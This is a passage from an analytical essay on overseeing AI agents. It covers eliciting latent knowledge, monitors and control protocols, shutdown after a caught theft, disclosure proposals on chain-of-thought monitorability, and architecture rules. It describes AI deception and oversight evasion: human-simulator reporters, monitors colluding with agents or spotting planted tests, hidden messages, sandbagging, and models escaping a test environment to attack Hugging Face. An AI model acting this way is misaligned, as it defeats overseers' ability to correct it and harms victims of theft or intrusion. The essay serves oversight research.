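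Training could produce a *direct translator*, which takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms. It could also produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two differ only when people would be wrong:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps the thief out | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
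| The thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| The thief takes it and clumsily tapes up a photograph | Obvious photograph | "No" | "No" |
| The thief takes it and fools the camera perfectly | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label the first three cases correctly, so both reporters get perfect scores in training. If the people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistakes.

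Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a theorem. An honest answer is the value the agent considers most probable:

honest answer = the *y* that maximises P_agent(y | what the agent observes)
simulator's answer = the *y* that maximises P_evaluator(y | what the evaluator observes)

The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and that the training method does not favor any one agent among those that perform equally well. Under these conditions, training may produce the simulator, so feedback on the agent's answers cannot guarantee honesty. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally will be a simulator.

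The theorem does not show how often training would go wrong. Real training methods are more likely to produce some networks than others that score equally well, and this bias might favour honesty. The proof covers only feedback on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest trying feedback from interpretability tools, but training against such a tool could make the tool unreliable.

Even an honest reporter might give the wrong answer. *Is ELK enough?* describes a predictor that tracks only what it needs to predict the video. Once a plan has permanently replaced the camera's input with false images, the predictor stops tracking the real diamond and tracks only the one in the images, so an honest translation of its contents would be "Yes, the diamond is there." People could avoid this by also asking whether anyone had tampered with the sensors, but they would need yet another question if the plan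 instead built a second AI that might tamper with them later. In the discussion below the essay, a commenter suggests also giving the reporter access to the planner, which may contain the reason for choosing the plan. The essay's author agrees that the examples would not apply to such a design.

### Predicted outcomes, simpler plans and shared concepts

When people cannot follow a plan, the most direct response is to ask the system what the plan will lead to. In the invoice example, the reviewer could skip the 300 changes and ask which payments will need fewer signatures afterwards. If people can observe the outcomes soon enough, the company can compare them with the system's predictions and learn how far to trust its answers. This comparison will not expose a false answer when, as in the vault example, the observable outcome looks the same whether or not the plan was harmful.

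Designers could instead restrict the system to plans that people can check. The vault would be allowed to lock its doors and sound an alarm, but not to run a thousand machines in a sequence nobody understood. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the risk, but they worry that plans people cannot follow may work so well that someone will build a system that uses them.

To let people check more plans, AI researcher John Schulman proposes a "leash" in his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. An AI would need a person's approval before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large payment. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so the AI might need to teach them the background and quiz them. A quiz would prevent the kind of careless clicking that Anthropic found, but the AI would choose what to teach,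 and a person could pass without learning about a risk that the lesson left out. Schulman also proposes that the model itself enforce the rule, which would not stop a model that had a reason to avoid asking. He expects people to face strong pressure to drop the leash because it slows work down. His most serious concern is that regulators would use it to stop AI from doing jobs it should be allowed to do.

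A more optimistic reply is that AI systems will probably have concepts that people can learn to read. Language models learn from human writing, and "the camera is showing a fake picture" is not a difficult idea. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers have used unlabelled examples to find patterns in activations that track truth. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and then, in real use, asking it to respond as if to an ideal evaluator. The model would have to extrapolate to an evaluator better than any used in training, so the method still depends on how the model generalises.

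ARC looks for training methods that would work even in the worst case, and it does not claim that human simulators are likely. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that the bad cases may or may not come up in practice, but they have been hard to rule out. Some contest entrants proposed detecting a human simulator by testing whether it helps to predict people's answers. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a scrambled simulator that would do badly on those tests and so escape detection.

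The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later suggested a method that does not require anyone to understand the whole plan. Normally, the diamond appears on camera because it was there a moment ago and nothing has moved it. If the predictor predicts that the diamond will appear for some other reason, a monitor could flag the plan. But the monitor could also flag harmless events, such as a guard moving the diamond to a new pedestal for cleaning. If such events were much more common than theft, most of the alarms would again be false.

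### Trusting the monitor

If people cannot judge a plan, they could have another AI judge it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a weak AI will probably fail to understand a stronger one, while an AI capable enough to understand it is "liable to be dangerous in its own right". In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because developers would need a trustworthy advanced AI to check whether an advanced AI was trustworthy.

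The objection is weaker when a harmful action breaks a clear rule. Anthropic's monitor can detect that a command will publish a private file without being as good a programmer as Claude. The objection is stronger for plans like the 300 changes to supplier records, because the monitor has to work out consequences that the agent may have worked out first.

Designers can also limit what an untrustworthy monitor could do by allowing it only to block actions or let them pass, so that it cannot steal money by itself. It could still let the agent's thefts through, especially if it were a copy of the agent and training had given both the same motive. To test for this, the company could mix known harmful plans into those the monitor reviews and check whether it flags them. But a monitor that could tell the planted plans from real ones might flag the planted ones and still let real thefts through.

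Another option is a monitor that has no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system designed only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. It has to express the hidden causes it reasons about as statements in ordinary language, so people can ask about them directly. The paper presents this as a partial answer to ELK, since the network might also hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. It also notes that training could favour predictions for their effects on the world, in which case the predictor would no longer be disinterested.

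### What a stop alone achieves

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an alarm does not show engineers how to give an AI better motives. They think engineers who had designed an AI from a mature theory of intelligence could trace the alarm to a flaw in the design and repair it, but nobody designed today's networks that way.

But a company can stop an agent without knowing how to repair it. If the monitor catches the invoice agent about to send £200,000 to a false supplier, the company keeps the money. It also has a record of the attempt to show the agent's developer and other customers, and it can return to an older system while it investigates.

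How much protection this gives depends on what the company does when the monitor catches a theft. Suppose the agent keeps trying to steal and the monitor has a 99 per cent chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. If the company blocks each theft but leaves the agent running, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the first 100 attempts will succeed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If it shuts the agent down permanently after the first confirmed attempt, the chance that any theft succeeds is 1 per cent, because the agent gets a second attempt only if the monitor misses the first. The shutdown must cover every copy of the agent, since they share the same weights and probably the same motive, and losing them all is a much larger loss to the company than blocking one payment. The assumption of independence is generous, because if the monitor has a blind spot, the agent can use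 the same trick every time.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that reading an AI's thoughts would be useful, but write that "it's not a solution". The calculation supports both parts of their view. Stopping the agent can prevent a particular theft and justify withdrawing the agent, but the company still has no agent it can trust with the same job. Stopping it also helps only if the monitor catches the first attempt that would do irreparable damage.

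### What the person responsible needs to see

Stopping individual actions does not prevent harm that builds up from many acceptable ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent reasonably declines a student's request for a meeting because the time is already taken. Over a week, however, most of the people it declines are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader considers mentoring an important part of her job and would object to this pattern, but she would not notice it by reviewing refusals one at a time.

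Baum and colleagues therefore want the person responsible for an agent to control it mainly before and after it acts. Beforehand, she writes a *normative agenda*, which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand the decision to her. After the agent has worked for a while, she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. The agenda can require her approval for irreversible actions by listing them among the conditions for handing over a decision.

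For the inspection to be useful, the system must keep enough of the reasoning behind each action to show how the action relates to the agenda. It must also combine many actions so that she can see patterns, such as the share of students among the people it turned away, and she must be able to read the result in the time she has. Baum and colleagues write that a system producing a million justifications that no human can read would fail this requirement, even if every justification were correct. Her revisions must then take effect before the agent has done much more work under the old agenda, and they would be too late if each one required retraining the model.

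The philosophers say this role carries a form of responsibility they call *strict moral answerability*. If the agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, the leader owes the people affected an explanation even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the mistake. She may be able to justify what happened, or excuse it by showing that she could not reasonably have known about a gap in the agenda. She deserves blame only if she can do neither. If she could not understand the readout, she would still owe an explanation but would lack the information to give one.

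They acknowledge that written agendas and regular inspections could create an illusion of control. A company could keep the documents to satisfy a regulator without anyone reading them carefully, much as Claude Code's users approve nearly every command. They offer a philosophical argument about what good oversight requires and have not tested whether people can carry it out. If a high-risk system cannot meet the requirements, they say, its owners should postpone using it until it can.

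## Keeping future systems readable under competition

The owner of an unreadable system loses more by postponing its use when competitors use a similar system without waiting. Developers face the same pressure, and may give up readable reasoning if a rival gains customers by doing so.

### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B both sell agents that process invoices, and each earns £50 million a year while both keep their agents' reasoning in text. A design that reasons mostly in activations would be cheaper to run, so a developer that switched to it alone would take £20 million of business from the other. It would also make serious failures harder to catch. Suppose each switch costs both developers an expected £15 million, because a scandal at one company would frighten the other's customers too. Their earnings, in millions of pounds, would be:

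| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | A 50, B 50 | A 15, B 55 |
| A switches | A 55, B 15 | A 20, B 20 |

Whatever B does, A earns £5 million more by switching, and the same is true for B. If each follows its own interest, both switch and earn £20 million, although both would have earned £50 million by staying readable. The table also leaves out harm to customers and the public, which the developers might not have to pay for.

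If the cheaper design won only £10 million of business, a developer would lose £5 million by switching to it, so neither would switch. An agreement that cost more than £5 million to break would also keep both developers' systems readable, provided each could find out what the other had built. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by the think tank IAPS, calls the cost of staying readable the "monitorability tax". The size of this tax compared with the benefits to society affects whether voluntary agreements could be enough or governments would have to act, alone or together.

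Estimates of this tax vary. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. But *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* includes a research summary showing that larger models use fewer loops. One model with 3.5 billion weights averaged 32 loops in training, while the largest looped model, with 20 billion, uses two. The essay's author had an AI model write this summary and had not read most of the papers. If the pattern holds for frontier models, developers would for now lose little by forgoing designs with dozens of loops.

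Developers have another commercial reason to hide a model's reasoning. Competitors can train a cheaper model on a better model's written reasoning, and this is harder when part of the reasoning never appears in text. But readable reasoning also helps developers. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

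### What developers would report

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure the monitorability of their models, publish the scores in system cards (the reports that companies release with new models), and use them in decisions about training and deployment. For example, a company whose scores fell late in training could release an earlier saved version of the model. The researchers wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything. A company also publishes a system card only after it has chosen the model's architecture and paid for the training.

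Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would give outsiders information earlier. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months before, including research prototypes they never intend to sell. Abandoning an unreadable design costs much less at the prototype stage, before a company has built its next product around it.

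Outside evaluators would verify the figures without having to see the secret architecture. They could interview employees and give them a way to report false answers. Companies would also disclose whether their agents communicate or store memories in activations. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to report any use of a high-depth model to train a low-depth one, because the second model might learn skills from the first that it could not have developed itself, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought.

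A single depth figure could be misleading if a company can easily change the model's depth. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Redwood's depth measure, warned that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for the time being. The 40-layer model in the earlier example has a depth of 6,560 if it runs all its layers twice per token, but would have a depth of 65,600 if the company later raised that to 20 times. Greenblatt therefore asked whether Astra could run at a much higher depth, and perform better, after little or no further training.

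Redwood also proposes tests in which a model must complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Testers would first tell the model to avoid being caught, then look for more effective prompts, and finally train it to hide what it was doing. Training matters because a model might deliberately do badly when it is only prompted. In other tests, auditors would be given a model with a known fault and asked to explain what it does wrong, when it does so, what motivates it, and what in its training caused the fault. Those tests would show whether a new architecture made motives, as well as plans, harder to find.

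*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, identifies more than 20 ways, not all of them architectural, in which people could lose their current ability to oversee AI. For example, models might learn to recognise tests, or store memories as lists of numbers. The researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profits. The report recommends that developers state which properties their safety claims rely on, track those properties, and forecast how long they will last. Suppose a company argues that its agent is safe because it can't plan a theft without writing the plan down. The company would then have to measure how much the agent can plan without writing, and estimate when the argument would stop being true of later versions.

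| Proposal | What developers would disclose | When | To whom | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Monitorability scores | With each new model | The public | Outsiders able to repeat the tests |
| Redwood Research | Depth, test results, and a policy on trading readability for performance | Regularly, for example every six months, and possibly after a large rise in depth | The public, with trade secrets removed; outside experts would see the full test results | The outside experts, who would also run their own tests |
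| Taylor and colleagues | Changes in the properties that safety claims rely on, with forecasts | Continually, with no fixed interval in the main recommendations | Readers of the company's risk assessments | The main recommendations name nobody |

Redwood's proposal would do most to solve the two developers' problem, because A could learn that B was preparing to switch before B had a finished product. But publishing the information doesn't penalise a company for switching. Each company would write its own policy on how much readability to give up, and could openly publish a permissive one.

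### OpenAI's promises and practices

After The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped design in Astra, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied with his statement about Astra's depth. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

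OpenAI's documents and Pachocki's statements mix promises about the future with descriptions of what the company does now:

| Subject | Promise or aim | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring is a core goal of its research | It evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and publishes results |
| Architecture | It will share more details of Astra's design, with no date given | It reports that its frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth |
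| Safety cases | It is writing a framework for them and hopes eventually to approach the standard of other safety-critical industries | It has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage |

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases for training an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. By 18 November, it listed them among the processes it had introduced. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This arrangement is stronger than a promise to do research, but OpenAI still judges its own evidence.

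The promises also leave OpenAI free to change course. Pachocki's figure describes the models of September 2026 and sets no limit for later ones, and a research goal of strengthening monitoring does not oblige the company to reject a faster design that weakens monitoring. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination, which would bind OpenAI's rivals too. This fits the two-developer example, in which neither company gains by holding back alone.

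OpenAI has done more on measurement. It added monitorability results to the system cards of several older models and released test data and code so that other developers could report comparable scores. Outsiders can repeat only some of the tests, because others use private data.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose on four measures: how naturally the reasoning reads, how faithful it is, how often a monitor detects problems, and how much monitoring improves with access to the reasoning. None of them disclosed all four. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the same companies plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which could give them common measures and perhaps a way to hold one another to an agreement.

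### Would a rule freeze today's architecture?

A rule against looped transformers would forbid some designs that are no deeper or harder to read than permitted ones. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that looping does not by itself suppress written reasoning. A looped model may write less because it does more computation before each token, but a larger ordinary model may write less for the same reason.

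One option is to regulate test results and let companies choose the design. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes that companies use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers have tried hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor could read text, activations or both. A company whose model evaded the monitor could build a better monitor or return to a more readable design.

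A critic in the same discussion expects this rule to fail under commercial pressure. By the time the results arrived, the company would have spent a great deal on the model, and its staff would argue over whether the testers had tried hard enough or whether a small repair had solved the problem. The tests also cover only the kinds of sabotage that someone thought to include. The rule's proposer replies that stopping a promising design before anyone had evidence of harm would be even harder.

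But that evidence may come too late. Suppose the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down doubles every year under an ordinary design and every six months under a new one. If both start at the same level, a test of the first models finds no difference. After two years, the amount has grown fourfold under the ordinary design and sixteenfold under the new one, and the company may already depend on the new design.

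The critic therefore suggests combining a limit on architecture with tests of monitorability. The limit would not have to be permanent. Redwood wants companies to state in advance what test results would show that a high-depth design was still readable, and a binding rule could use such results to grant exceptions to the limit. This would slow the adoption of new designs, but developers would have to show that a design was readable before it became difficult to abandon.

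### Is depth a good enough measure to regulate?

A limit on depth would sometimes catch harmless designs, as DeepSeek's rescaling procedure showed, and miss dangerous ones, such as a group of agents that share activations.

Nobody knows where to set the limit either. Fabien Roger once proposed counting a model as relying mainly on text if no hidden path was longer than 100,000 operations. He estimated that one forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes about 400 operations, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still meet the definition. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute considers such generous limits almost meaningless. Experts in circuit complexity told him that limiting a circuit's depth restricts what it can compute only if the limit is very low.

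Small differences in depth may matter too. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would make those tasks about six times as long, so "within a factor of two" would allow a large change. The estimate is uncertain, and loops probably add less than new layers do. By another rough estimate in the essay, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors.

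These problems are good reasons not to treat low depth as proof of safety, but regulators could use depth to decide which designs need further testing. A company can calculate depth before training, then measure what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research suggests checking whether a new design improves these unwritten abilities out of proportion to the model's general ability. This check would also reveal some changes that leave depth the same.

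### Could reading activations replace reading text?

Protecting written reasoning also might not be worth the effort. Pachocki says chain-of-thought monitoring is getting worse for reasons that do not depend on architecture. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained commands but no written reasoning. If better tools could read activations directly, a rule requiring written reasoning would make models less efficient without making them safer.

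OpenAI already uses such tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's activations. Other models then examine its reasoning and commands, and alert a person if necessary. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through this system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to that attack. In a new incident that September, a model reached the live internet and the system flagged it within 15 minutes.

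Neither result shows that probes could do the job alone, because the system also reads text. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al.) calls methods that read a model's internals a promising backstop, but judges the more advanced ones too immature for broad use where safety depends on them. It recommends keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible while researchers develop those methods. Researchers can also use the text to check a new tool, for example by testing whether the tool can find a plan the model has written down by reading its activations. If developers abandoned text before these tools were ready, they would lose that check.
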